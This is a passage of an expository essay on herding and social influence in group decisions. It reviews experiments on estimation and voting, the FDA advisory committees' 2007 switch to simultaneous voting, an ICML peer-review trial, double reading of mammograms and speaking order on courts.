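Becker and colleagues found that when members exchange estimates before voting, the vote can get worse even while the average estimate gets better. In one trial of the 2017 network experiment, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. The researchers asked how the group would have voted on whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories. At first, 74 percent of the estimates were below 600, and the mean was 435. After people saw each other's estimates, the mean rose to 466, closer to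 the truth. But 84 percent of the estimates were now below 600, because some people whose first estimates were on the correct side of 600 had moved below it, toward the average.

Becker and colleagues worked out that if a group converges on a single number, its initial majority grows unless the cutoff lies between the group's initial median and that number. This condition does not depend on the true value. They tested a version of the rule for groups that had not fully converged, using data from three earlier experiments, including the Zurich one. On average, it correctly predicted whether the majority would grow in 76 to 84 percent of cases. In the same data, the mean estimate became more accurate in 55 to 72 percent of trials. The average can therefore easily improve while a wrong majority grows.

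They advise groups to discuss the estimate but not the verdict, and to compare their average with the cutoff instead of voting. In the calorie example, this would still have given the wrong verdict, since the average of 466 is also below 600. But the average moved toward the cutoff, which would have been a reason for more doubt, while the vote moved toward consensus. They recommend that members vote independently if the rules require a vote. They also note that their participants saw only answers. A minority with a convincing argument might do better, though they expect this to be the exception.

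### Answering in turn

In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, Frey and van de Rijt (2020) studied groups whose members answered each yes-or-no question in turn. When people could see earlier answers, individuals were more likely to be right, but majorities were less likely to be.

Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, show how these two seemingly incompatible results can both be true. For example, three groups of three might each have two people who would be right on their own and one who would be wrong. If everyone answers alone, six of the nine people are right, and so are all three majorities. If they answer in turn instead, a person who is right might speak first in two of the groups and persuade the one who would have been wrong, so all three members are right. In the third group,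 the person who is wrong might speak first and persuade one of the others. Seven of the nine people are then right, but only two of the three majorities are, because the extra correct answers are in groups whose majorities were already right.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale with the fifteen reviewers in the cascade model. Hearing earlier votes makes each later reviewer slightly more accurate, but it makes the majority much less accurate than it would be in a secret vote.

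Frey and van de Rijt's finding applies to questions that most people would get right alone. They left out questions that most people would get wrong. They predicted the opposite result for those, because a well-informed person who happens to speak first can lead the group to the right answer.

Early wrong answers can also mislead a much larger crowd. Simoiu and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,000 questions in which some participants saw the crowd's current answer, others saw the three most recent answers, and others saw three answers from the most confident people. A control group saw no one else's answers. Seeing recent answers or those of the most confident people made no significant difference. When participants saw the current answer, the crowd got 67 percent of multiple-choice questions right, compared with 72 percent in the control group.

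The first three people to answer each question saw no one else's response, so chance determined whether a crowd started well or badly. After a bad start, crowds that saw only recent or confident answers recovered, but crowds that saw the current answer did not. This happened even though the display showed how few people were behind that answer.

For numerical questions, the evidence of harm is weaker, and whether influence hurt the crowds again depends on the measure. The crowd that saw the current answer outranked 63 percent of individuals, compared with 66 percent for the control crowd. But its average error was smaller, at 19 percent of the true value compared with 22 percent for the control crowd.

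Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of a first opinion more directly in 2013, on a website similar to Reddit. They gave comments a random first vote, so any effect on later ratings had to come from influence, not from the comment's quality. According to Simoiu and colleagues, seeing earlier ratings biased later ones enough to affect the overall outcome. This is good evidence that an arbitrary first vote can affect later ratings, but weaker evidence about accuracy, since nobody can look up the correct rating of a comment.

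A wrong first decision may also make people who don't follow it less accurate later. Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026), in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, modeled people who gather evidence at the same time and decide once they are confident enough. Seeing others decide made them faster and more accurate on average. But when the first decision was wrong, it often left some of the group undecided, and their later decisions were less accurate. This problem was worse in larger groups.

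### When influence helps, harms or changes nothing

*The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) finds that influence generally improves a group's numerical estimate if the gain in individual accuracy outweighs the loss of diversity. When everyone moves the same fraction of the way toward the mean, the gain and loss cancel and the mean doesn't change. The gain is larger when members have answered alone first, have roughly equal influence, and change their answers less when they are right. A person who has most of the influence and pulls the group away from the truth makes the loss larger.

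People are not especially good at judging how much weight to give others' answers. In an experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), participants underestimated how often earlier participants had been right, guessing 57 to 60 percent of the time. Giving others' answers too little weight keeps a group's answers diverse, but members who are badly wrong then correct themselves less than they should.

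Reports of other people's answers can also be wrong. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) points out that many experiments assume people see exactly what others meant to tell them. If a panel's chair summarizes a straw poll badly, every member who relies on the summary makes the same mistake, and averaging their answers can't remove it.

For yes-or-no questions, Yang and Grenier tried to reconcile the conflicting experiments with a single model. The probability that a person answers correctly is

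*(1 − w) × I + w × S*

where *I* is the chance of being right alone, *w* is the weight on other people's answers, and *S* is the chance of being right by following others. *S* exaggerates whatever the others favor. If 60 percent of them give the correct answer, a person who relies on them entirely gives it 69 percent of the time. The model's predictions depend on whether people answer in turn or all revise at once:

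| Procedure | Question most people get right alone | Question most people get wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in turn | Majority less accurate | Majority more accurate |
| Revising at once, moderate influence | Majority more accurate | Majority less accurate |
| Revising at once, very strong influence | Majority less accurate | Majority more accurate |

Answering in turn is riskier on easier questions because one person who speaks first and is wrong can mislead the group. When everyone answers at once, many people have to be wrong to have the same effect.

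Yang and Grenier also analyzed data from four experiments, using questions that 40 to 60 percent of people could answer alone. In the three experiments where people answered in turn, the groups fell into two clusters, one mostly right and the other mostly wrong. A panel that nearly agreed on such a question might have nearly agreed on the opposite answer in another run. In the fourth experiment, where group members all revised their answers at once, the groups did not split this way, but members had only two rounds to influence each other.

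The prediction that moderate influence helps when everyone revises at once may not apply to reviewers who have already committed to a verdict. In the model, people consult their own judgment afresh in every round, so a majority that was wrong by bad luck tends to dissolve. That describes people who look at the evidence again better than it describes such reviewers.

Nearly all of these experiments showed people others' answers but not the reasons behind them, which may matter more. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), AI models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar. Their estimates improved a little when they saw each other's numbers and much more when they discussed the problem. Joaquin Navajas found the same pattern in experiments with small groups of people.

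## What happened when FDA advisory committees stopped voting in turn?

Most of the people in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and little depended on their answers. The FDA's advisory committees provide evidence from experts judging real drugs. In the summer of 2007, all the committees stopped voting in turn and began voting at the same time. Transcripts of their meetings cover the years before and after the change.

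The FDA consults advisory committees of outside specialists when it finds a drug or medical device hard to judge. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes how they work. A committee normally has eleven regular members, often joined by guests with special expertise. At a public meeting that usually lasts a day, the company and FDA staff present their data. Members discuss the data and then vote on questions such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

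The vote is only advice, but the FDA usually takes it. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou report that the agency follows about 82 percent of majority recommendations and 97 percent of unanimous ones. Unanimous cases are probably clearer to begin with, but a committee that looks more united than it is could still mislead the agency.

### Voting around the table

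Under the old procedure, the chair picked a member to start, and members took turns stating their name and vote, often with reasons. They went in seating order, which was sometimes reversed between questions. The chair and the committee's executive secretary drew up the seating plan. Newham and Midjord quote from a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, where the chair called first on a Dr. Katona, who replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

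Members who voted later had heard more of their colleagues' votes. Urfalino and Costa found that at a 2003 meeting on the lung drug Ariflo, one member answered "maybe" and asked to pass to hear the others first. The chair allowed it but pointed out that not everybody could pass. Another member at that meeting thought the right answer to a safety question was no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". In 2001, the last of nine members to vote on the arthritis drug Kineret remarked that the count stood at 5 to 2, so his vote would not affect the result.

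Some chairs encouraged members to keep listening during the roll call, which made it partly a last round of discussion. Before a 2006 vote on the antibiotic Ketek, the chair told members they could change their votes after hearing everyone's reasons.

The FDA changed the procedure during a controversy over drug safety. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx in 2004, and in February 2005 a joint committee of 32 voters narrowly supported letting it return. *The New York Times* then found that ten of the 32 had financial ties to drug companies. Critics already suspected that conformity on the committees favored the industry, and the high share of unanimous votes made them more suspicious.

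### What the FDA changed

The committees began voting simultaneously before the FDA published its new policy. Chan and Markou checked the transcripts and found that the switch came on August 1, 2007, while Urfalino and Costa date the reform to July 30. Chan and Markou also date the written guidance to that August, but the agency did not announce the draft, *Draft Guidance for Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Members* (2007), until November 19. The final version, *Guidance for Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Members* (2008), took effect on August 5, 2008.

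In the final text, the FDA (2008) recommends that members vote at the same time, for example by raising hands, holding up cards or writing on ballots. Someone then reads each member's name and vote aloud for the public record, and members may explain their votes. Nobody should discuss the question during the vote.

In explaining the change, the agency cited Banerjee's and Callander's models of sequential voting and warned that early votes could create "momentum" that influenced later voters, perhaps without their noticing. It thought a passionate audience might make this worse. It also worried that remarks during a roll call could change the meaning of the question, so that members at opposite ends of the table would be voting on different questions.

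The FDA still lets members influence each other before the vote. It asks the chair to encourage a "robust discussion" and to draw out the views of all members, including those who can't vote, so that voters hear every concern before they decide. Members can announce during the discussion how they intend to vote, and no one collects their private verdicts before it starts.

The FDA also rejected secret ballots because it wants to link each opinion to the expert who holds it. Members therefore have as much reason as before to worry about how their votes will look in the newspapers. Urfalino and Costa add that secrecy would often have failed anyway, since a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted.

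### How many votes did members copy?

Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 yes-or-no votes on 813 questions from transcripts between 1996 and 2014. Members voted by roll call on 375 questions and simultaneously on 438. They were unanimous on 48 percent of the roll-call questions but only 29 percent of the simultaneous ones. After adjusting for differences between questions and between members, the researchers found that members also agreed with the person just before them in the seating order about 6 percentage points more often in roll calls.

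Herding would produce this pattern, but so would easier cases before 2007. To distinguish between these explanations, Newham and Midjord used their model of committee voting, in which some members rely only on their private evidence and the rest also consider any earlier votes they can see.

Suppose a member begins with no leaning, and her own reading of the trial gives a 45 percent chance that yes is the right answer. Newham and Midjord estimate that members need a probability of about 58 percent before they vote yes, so on her own she would vote no. But if the earlier votes favor yes by odds of 4 to 1, combining them with her own evidence raises her estimate to about 77 percent, and she casts a herd vote for yes. A colleague whose own reading came to 70 percent might give the earlier votes just as much weight, but he would vote yes with or without them.

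The change in procedure helps the researchers estimate how often this happened, because simultaneous ballots show how members vote on their own evidence. If members generally agree, their private evidence must be fairly accurate. If one member keeps voting no when others vote yes, she probably has a higher standard of proof. The researchers then look at the order of votes in the roll calls. If twelve members split 8 to 4 and all voted on their own evidence, the four dissenters could be anywhere in the order, but if members were following an early lead, dissent should become rarer once that lead had formed.

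Newham and Midjord estimate from their model that 48 percent of members were open to influence from earlier votes, and that about 9 percent of all roll-call votes were herd votes. The second figure is much smaller because most members' own evidence already agreed with the earlier votes. On a committee of eleven, 9 percent is about one vote, which is enough to turn a 10 to 1 result into a unanimous one. In simulations of committees with no initial leaning, 25 percent of roll calls were unanimous, compared with 9 percent of simultaneous votes. When the committees leaned strongly toward yes from the start, the figures were 43 and 29 percent.

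Temporary members, whom the FDA invites for a particular meeting, were more open to influence than regular members (55 percent versus 38 percent). First-time members were also more likely to side with the majority of those who had already voted. This could be a problem for any panel that brings in a specialist for one case, because the specialist may know the most about the subject and still defer to the regular members.

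These estimates depend on the model, and the simpler evidence on voting order is weak. Members who voted later in a roll call were not significantly more likely to side with the majority of votes already cast, although they had more votes to follow. The model also leaves out discussion. Members often gave reasons with their votes, and the model counts a member as herding even if she changed her mind because she heard a good argument.

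### Did members discuss the drugs differently?

Chan and Markou think the new procedure also changed the discussion before the vote. A member who expects a roll call can stay quiet and learn her colleagues' views from the votes cast before hers. If everyone will vote at once, she has to ask them beforehand. Members know the voting procedure before the meeting starts, so they can adjust their behavior from the beginning.

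The researchers studied 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, at which committees voted on 1,091 questions about particular drugs and devices. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45 percent to 26 percent. When the researchers adjusted for the type of product, the wording of the question, the makeup of the committee and other factors, the fall was smaller, from 44.5 to 32.1 percent.

The researchers measured the breadth of discussion with software that places words in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together. A meeting counts as broader if its words fill a larger volume of that space. Breadth rose modestly after the switch. The variance of the words' positions grew by about 3 percent in the average dimension. This is a rough measure, because a discussion can cover many topics without bringing out any important facts.

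But other changes in members' behavior fit the explanation. The share of questions they addressed to a fellow voter by name rose from 8.0 to 9.9 percent. Members' speaking time became more equal, as did the confidence and status their language conveyed, so the quieter members seem to have contributed more.

Broader meetings were less likely to end in unanimous votes. Chan and Markou estimate that breadth accounts for 52.5 percent of the fall in unanimity. Once they allow for breadth, the remaining effect of the voting procedure is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but its margin of error also includes the entire original drop, so this result does not rule out herding. They also assume that nothing else made discussions broader and votes more divided, though a difficult drug could easily do both.

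### Were the recommendations any better?

Less agreement is an improvement only if the committees' advice became more accurate. Chan and Markou therefore looked at what happened to 215 drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved. They counted a recommendation as a mistake if the drug later left the market over safety or efficacy or received a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

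| What happened after approval | Roll call | Simultaneous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Drug left the market | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drug without a boxed warning received one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Drug with a boxed warning received a stronger one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

The committees achieved this without rejecting more drugs. They recommended 67 percent of the drugs before the switch and 72 percent after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

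The evidence on withdrawals is weak. If the eleven withdrawals had been distributed at random among the 215 drugs, six or more would have fallen in the older group about one time in ten. The older drugs had also been on sale longer, which gave problems more time to appear. Chan and Markou used a method that allows for this and found no statistically significant difference in withdrawals.

The fall in new boxed warnings was significant, with an estimated rate 94 percent lower after the switch. That seems too large a drop for a change in voting procedure alone to have caused, especially since committees were recommending about the same share of drugs as before. It may be partly because more drugs already had a boxed warning when they were approved, 53 percent of the later drugs compared with 39 percent of the earlier ones. Committees may have become better at spotting dangers in advance, as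 Chan and Markou suggest. Or the FDA, after the criticism over Vioxx, may have become quicker to require warnings from the start, leaving fewer to add later. The share of drugs with either a new or a strengthened warning fell less sharply, from 20 of 70 to 20 of 145, though that is still a large drop.

These figures also cover only one kind of mistake, because if a committee wrongly advises against a good drug, the FDA will probably reject it and nobody will find out how it would have performed on the market. A procedure that makes dissent easier might lead to more of these mistakes. The steady rate of recommendations is somewhat reassuring, but it can't show whether committees were advising against the right drugs.

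### What else changed in 2007

All the committees switched at the same time, so none kept the roll call for comparison. Anything else that changed around 2007 could explain part of the difference.

The most obvious alternative explanation is a change in who sat on the committees. At about the same time, the FDA made it harder for experts with financial ties to drug companies to get permission to serve. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees* finds little significant evidence that members voted in their financial interests, but also that an act of Congress that effectively excluded members with such ties sharply reduced the committees' average expertise. Less expert members may disagree more about the same trial, which would make unanimous votes rarer under any voting procedure.

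Chan and Markou adjusted for the value of members' financial conflicts. In their data, committees with more conflicts had broader discussions, so excluding members with conflicts should have narrowed discussions, but discussions became broader. The researchers also compared meetings within three years of the switch, meetings under the same chair, and committees on which most members had served both before and after, and their results held up each time. A change in membership is therefore a less likely explanation for the fall in unanimity, though these checks don't rule out a broader shift in how the FDA and its advisers thought about risk.

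### What voting aloud did

Urfalino and Costa argue instead that the end of voting aloud mattered more than the end of voting in turn. A member who votes aloud can add conditions, and these can change what the vote means.

The 2005 vote on Vioxx is their most striking example. The official count was 17 to 15 in favor of letting the drug return, but four of the 17 had said things like "yes, but only for children", when the FDA had asked about adults at a specific dose. If we set those four votes aside as answers to a different question, the result is 15 to 13 against.

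A 2006 vote on the safety of Celebrex for children with arthritis went 8 to 7 against, with one abstention. Four of the seven yes votes applied only to short-term use. Another member asked whether he could vote yes for the short term and no for the long term, but the chair wanted a single answer, so the member voted no. He seems to have agreed with the four who voted yes only for short-term use, even though his vote counted as a no.

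Conditions like these seldom changed a result. Urfalino and Costa studied 38 votes from the last two and a half years of the roll call, and removing the conditional votes would have reversed only the one on Vioxx. But the button that replaced the spoken vote can hide members' doubts. At a 2003 meeting, a committee voted 9 to 1 that five years of data were enough to judge a cancer-prevention treatment, and five of the nine gave answers such as "a barely yes". A silent vote would have recorded those five as plain approvals unless they explained themselves afterwards. In 1992, an Institute of Medicine committee considered letting members vote on a scale, for example from one to nine, but found the idea too novel to recommend.

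Some members who would once have given a lukewarm yes now seem to abstain. Abstentions rose from 4 of 737 individual votes before the reform to 51 of 1,236 after it. Chan and Markou do not count a vote as unanimous if anyone abstains, so part of the fall in unanimity they found could come from members who were no more opposed to the drug than before. That part is probably not large, since Newham and Midjord counted only yes and no votes and found a similar fall.

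In Urfalino and Costa's own sample, the share of votes that were unanimous fell only from 45 to 36 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce with 38 votes before the reform and 83 after. Divided votes with a majority of at least 75 percent rose from 24 to 35 percent, so the total share of votes with at least that much agreement hardly changed. They conclude that most agreement on these committees was genuine, and that the roll call added a little conformity.

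### Copied votes or better discussion?

All three explanations could be partly right, but they can't all be as important as their proponents suggest. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, herding alone raised the share of unanimous votes by 14 to 16 percentage points. The actual gap in their data was 19 points, which leaves little for discussion to explain, but Chan and Markou attribute about half of the fall to discussion.

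Newham and Midjord's model may overstate herding because it doesn't account for changes in discussion. If members talked less openly before a roll call, they may have voted with a narrower set of shared facts and agreed more for that reason. The model's estimate of herding could include some of that agreement. Chan and Markou may overstate the role of discussion, partly because harder cases may have caused both the broader discussions and the divided votes.

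The transcripts show some cases of influence, but not how common it was. Urfalino and Costa found five meetings before the reform at which members switched votes. At four of them, one or two members switched after a colleague commented or discussion resumed, which looks more like persuasion than copying. At the fifth, in 2005, the committee voted twice on Bextra, a drug similar to Vioxx. Between the votes, a member objected to the number of abstentions. Abstentions then fell from eight to two, and the margin in favor of keeping the drug on the market shrank from eight votes to four. But if a member arrived intending to vote no and voted yes after hearing six colleagues do so, the transcript would not show the change.

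The advice is the same whichever explanation matters most. Chan and Markou recommend that committee members share information but keep their judgments to themselves until everyone has voted. They take this distinction between information and judgments from Urfalino and Costa.

### Speaking order still matters

Simultaneous voting does not change the order in which people speak during the discussion. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, Broniatowski and Magee studied votes from 1997 to 2005 on the FDA panel that reviews heart and circulation devices. The panel used both voting procedures in those years, before the 2007 reform. Members whose seats made them speak later more often voted in the minority, both in roll calls (*P* = 0.0058) and in simultaneous votes (*P* = 0.045).

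This fits poorly with a simple account of herding, in which most dissenters should come early, before a majority has formed. Part of the reason may be that the researchers looked only at votes with a minority. If everyone followed the first few speakers, the vote was unanimous and dropped out of the sample. Early speakers may also decide which issues the panel spends its time on, so that members with other concerns speak too late to change minds. Seating was not random, so whoever set the seating plan may have happened to put likely dissenters toward the end.

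The result for simultaneous votes is barely significant by the usual test and comes from a single panel. Still, it is reason to doubt that an electronic vote at the end of a day's meeting gives every member's view an equal chance. A chair could vary who speaks first, or ask members to write down their main concerns before anyone speaks.

### The committees in 2026

FDA committees still vote on individual products. In June 2026, one unanimously backed Moderna's flu vaccine (Alvarado, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*, 2026). Two votes in late July were divided. One panel voted 9 to 3 that Capricor had not provided substantial evidence that its cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease works (Fidler, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*, 2026). The next day, another panel voted 10 to 3 that the results for Replimune's melanoma treatment were meaningful,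 although the FDA's own scientists had doubts (Gardner, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*, 2026). These tallies can't show whether members voted simultaneously, which the 2008 guidance recommends but does not require.

The most disputed vote of the summer was on a group of unapproved drugs called peptides, which are popular with followers of Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Before the meeting, Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that some of the panel's experts promoted the drugs. The panel narrowly recommended broader use of four of them, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective, as Fidler reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (2026). Voting simultaneously can keep members from copying each other, but it doesn't change opinions they held before they were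 appointed. The FDA's choice of members may soon matter even more, since on September 30 the agency announced a nationwide drive to recruit new ones (FDA, 2026).

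## Do judges, peer reviewers and doctors follow whoever speaks first?

All the FDA's committees changed their voting procedure at once, so it is hard to know how much of the later disagreement the change caused. Assigning the first speaker at random gives a cleaner test. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues did this at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where thousands of researchers review each other's papers, in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020).

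### The ICML experiment

Three or four reviewers typically read each paper and separately submit a written review with a score from 1 to 6. After the authors reply, the reviewers read each other's reviews and discuss the paper online. An area chair, similar to a journal's associate editor, oversees the discussion and helps make the final decision. Some area chairs start the discussion by calling on the most critical reviewer, others on the most favorable or the most senior. If reviewers tend to follow whoever speaks first, this arbitrary choice affects which papers are accepted.

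The researchers chose 1,544 papers with middling average scores and at least one reviewer leaning towards acceptance and one towards rejection. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for 755 of these papers, chosen at random, and the most negative reviewer to open it for the other 789.

A request like this could also change who takes part. At another machine-learning conference in 2016, reviewers posted a message about only 30 percent of the papers assigned to them. Prompting a paper's biggest supporter might bring in someone who would otherwise have stayed silent, which would help the paper even if nobody followed the first speaker. To balance this, the researchers later asked the reviewer at the opposite extreme to join in too. Participation was nearly the same in both groups. Neither the reviewers nor the area chairs knew about the experiment.

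| | Most positive reviewer asked to open | Most negative reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive reviewer opened | 53% | 9% |
| Most negative reviewer opened | 15% | 59% |
| Opener's average initial score | 4.03 | 2.76 |
| Change in the average score of all reviewers | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |

The acceptance rate was 4 percentage points lower in the first group, although herding toward the opener should have raised it. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size (*P* = 0.12). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 8 points lower to 1 point higher, so a favorable opener probably gave papers little or no advantage. The requests changed the opener for fewer than half of the papers, so the effect of actually changing the opener could be a little over twice as large, but even then the upper end of the interval is an increase of only about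 2 points.

The openers' own scores moved toward those of the other reviewers, falling by an average of 0.10 in the first group and rising by an average of 0.20 in the second. Stelmakh and colleagues consider whether a critical opener who raises their score might make the other reviewers more generous, which would fit the second group's higher acceptance rate, but they found no significant evidence of this either.

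### What the null result leaves open

Before discussion began in the trial, every reviewer had submitted a verdict and could read all the others. The first speaker had little left to reveal, and the other reviewers each had a written position to defend. The seven reviewers in the imaginary hospital vote had neither protection, because they spoke in turn without writing anything down first. The trial therefore tests whether speaking order matters after members have judged independently, and its result is encouraging for panels that collect written verdicts first. The trial can't show that the written reviews prevented herding, because every group wrote them.

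The test was also weaker for papers whose outcome was never in much doubt. After the discussions, area chairs classed only 30 percent of the papers in the experiment as borderline, compared with 18 percent of the rest. The researchers only compared discussions opened by one of the two most extreme reviewers, so an opener with a moderate view might have had a different effect.

The reviewers did influence each other. In both groups, the standard deviation of a paper's scores fell by about a fifth during the discussion, while the average hardly moved. The Zurich students' estimates changed in much the same way. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an earlier study of doctors reviewing the quality of hospital care, in which discussion increased agreement within pairs of doctors but not between pairs. If the pairs had been converging on the right answer, agreement between pairs should have risen too.

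Earlier laboratory experiments had found that the first solution proposed in a group predicted its decision better than the members' initial opinions did. But the first speakers in those experiments had volunteered, and assertive people may sway a group whether or not they speak first. When Suzanne Weisband chose the first speaker at random in a 1992 experiment, that person had much less influence than a volunteer. Her participants knew that the choice was random, so they may have discounted what the first speaker said. The ICML reviewers didn't know that their first speaker was chosen at random, and they still showed no sign of following that person.

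### Reviewers who saw invented scores

Experts can be open to influence even when speaking order makes no difference. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited faculty at seven US medical schools to review 47 research proposals in a real funding competition. Each reviewer scored a proposal alone, from 1 to 8, and then saw a range of invented scores attributed to other reviewers. The whole range was always above or below the reviewer's own score. The awards depended only on the first scores, so the invented ones could not affect who received a grant.

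Reviewers changed their scores in 47 percent of the 393 reviews analyzed, nearly always by one point, and in all but one case toward the invented scores. In 30 control reviews, where reviewers could revise but saw only their own scores again, nobody changed a score. Reviewers who had given middling scores were about equally likely to revise upward and downward. It made no difference whether the invented scores were attributed to reviewers in the same discipline.

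At the ends of the scale, however, reviewers lowered very good scores 64 percent of the time and raised very bad ones only 24 percent of the time. This could hurt proposals that divide opinion. If one reviewer gives a proposal 8 and another gives it 2, and each revises by one point at those rates, the average falls from 5 to 4.8, while a proposal that got 5 from both would stay at 5. Teplitskiy and colleagues suggest that committees may therefore favor safe projects even if their individual members like risky ones. Reviewers chose their own first scores, so the comparison is not fully randomized, and those who give a 2 may differ from those who give an 8. The gap remained, though, after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' confidence, expertise and other characteristics.

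Women revised their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the gap was larger in subfields with few women. The most cited tenth of reviewers revised about 24 points less often than others. These differences persisted after adjustment for factors including how far each reviewer's score was from the average of the other reviewers' scores. A panel that lets members revise may therefore give more weight to its most eminent members, even when nobody knows who gave which score.

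Some of this revision was sensible, because under the standard model for combining estimates, nearly everyone should have moved at least a little toward the other scores. As in many of the cascade experiments, people gave others' opinions too little weight. Since the scores were invented, the experiment can't show whether seeing real scores would have made the reviews more accurate.

It is also compatible with the ICML result. The medical reviewers saw unanimous disagreement, which pulled them in one direction. The ICML reviewers saw both favorable and unfavorable reviews, regardless of who opened the discussion, and drifted toward the middle.

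### The second reader of a mammogram

In many European breast-screening programs, two specialists read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some screening centers hide the first reader's decision from the second, and others don't. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices across 1,119,191 women at 43 centers in England, where a third reader or a group settles disagreements.

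When the first reader voted to recall a woman after her first screening, the second reader agreed an estimated 74.7 percent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 percent if they could not. When the first reader voted against recall, the second voted for it 2.3 percent of the time, whether or not they could see the first decision. Second readers seem to have been influenced only by decisions to recall. This matters because, at most centers, two votes for recall send the woman straight to further tests, while a disagreement would have led to another review of her case.

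Centers that hid the first reader's decision recalled slightly fewer women than centers that showed it (39.6 versus 41.6 per thousand) but found about as many cancers. A larger share of the women they recalled had cancer (22.1 versus 20.6 percent). Part of the difference in recalls can't come from copying, because first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women at the centers that hid it. Those centers may have had more experienced readers or different patients. However, six centers used both practices, and they also recalled fewer women when the decision was hidden, so differences between centers are less likely to explain the whole result.

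A Dutch program instead recalled every woman on whom the two readers disagreed. It also alternated between hidden and visible first readings from month to month, which made the comparison fairer. According to Cooper and colleagues, the program caught 83 percent of cancers when the first reading was hidden and 76 percent when it was visible, but hiding it also led to more false alarms. Second readers who copied an alarm did not change the outcome, because one reader's alarm was enough for a recall. The additional cancers missed when the first reading was visible were therefore probably missed because second readers dropped their own suspicions after seeing an all-clear, which the English readers did not appear to do.

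The harm from copying depends on how a panel combines its verdicts. In England, hiding the first reading seems mainly to have spared healthy women further tests. In the Netherlands, hiding it led readers to find more cancers but also to send more healthy women for tests.

Despite this evidence, hiding the first reading from the second reader is not standard. European guidelines once recommended it but no longer do for routine screening. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (2023) notes that UK reporting systems let second readers choose to see the first reader's decision.

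### When a second diagnosis is worth having

Keeping doctors' opinions independent helps only if combining them produces better diagnoses than one good doctor would make alone. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Diagnoses* describes a 2016 study by Ralf Kurvers and colleagues, who used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. They put the doctors into hypothetical groups and combined each group's diagnoses either by majority vote or by taking the most confident doctor's diagnosis. With both methods, groups outperformed their best member only when the members were about equally accurate.

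If three doctors are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If their accuracy rates are instead 90, 70 and 60 percent, the majority is right only 83 percent of the time, and the hospital would do better to ask the best doctor alone. To identify that doctor, the hospital needs a record of past cases with known outcomes.

Without such a record, a group is often the safer choice. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined physicians' separate lists of possible diagnoses for online cases. Combined lists from as few as two physicians were more accurate than individual physicians' lists, and accuracy rose as groups grew to nine. Groups of nonspecialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. The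 doctors in these studies never met, so the results support pooling independent opinions but can't show how discussion would have changed accuracy.

### Judges, and letting the junior member go first

Judges have reasons to go along with their colleagues, since a dissent means extra work and may harm a judge's reputation. *Dissent Aversion and Sequential Voting in the Brazilian Supreme Court* (Lopes, 2019) calls this reluctance "dissent aversion". Many studies have found that judges on US federal appeals courts are influenced by the colleagues who hear a case with them. *Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns* (Fischman, 2015) argues that this influence is best understood as an effect of how those colleagues vote, rather than of their personal characteristics. But judges can influence each other in any order, so this is not evidence that they follow whoever speaks first.

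Courts have long worried about speaking order. In capital cases, the Talmud requires the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, to hear first from the lesser judges, who sat on the side benches. Military courts have traditionally polled their most junior officers first for a similar reason.

The US Supreme Court once followed a version of this rule. The justices spoke in order of seniority but, according to *Conference*, an account of their private meetings, customarily voted in reverse order, with the chief justice last. The voting order probably did little to protect junior justices, who had already heard their seniors' views. *Passing and Strategic Voting on the US Supreme Court* describes each justice giving a view and a preliminary vote in the same turn, starting with the chief justice.

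Letting juniors speak first can fail to prevent conformity. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, model experts who speak in turn and want to look well informed once the truth comes out. If earlier speakers have made one answer likely enough, an expert with contrary evidence concludes that her evidence is probably wrong. She gives the expected answer to protect her reputation, and listeners learn nothing from her answer.

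Suppose four experts judge whether a system is safe, and the odds that it is safe start out even. From least to most expert, A is right 62.5 percent of the time, B 64.3 percent, C 73.5 percent and D 83.3 percent, and everyone knows these rates. Favorable evidence from A multiplies the odds by 5/3, from B by 9/5, from C by 25/9 and from D by 5. Unfavorable evidence divides them by the same amount. If A, B and C have favorable evidence and D has unfavorable evidence, the combined evidence makes the odds 5 to 3 that the system is safe, so the panel should approve it.

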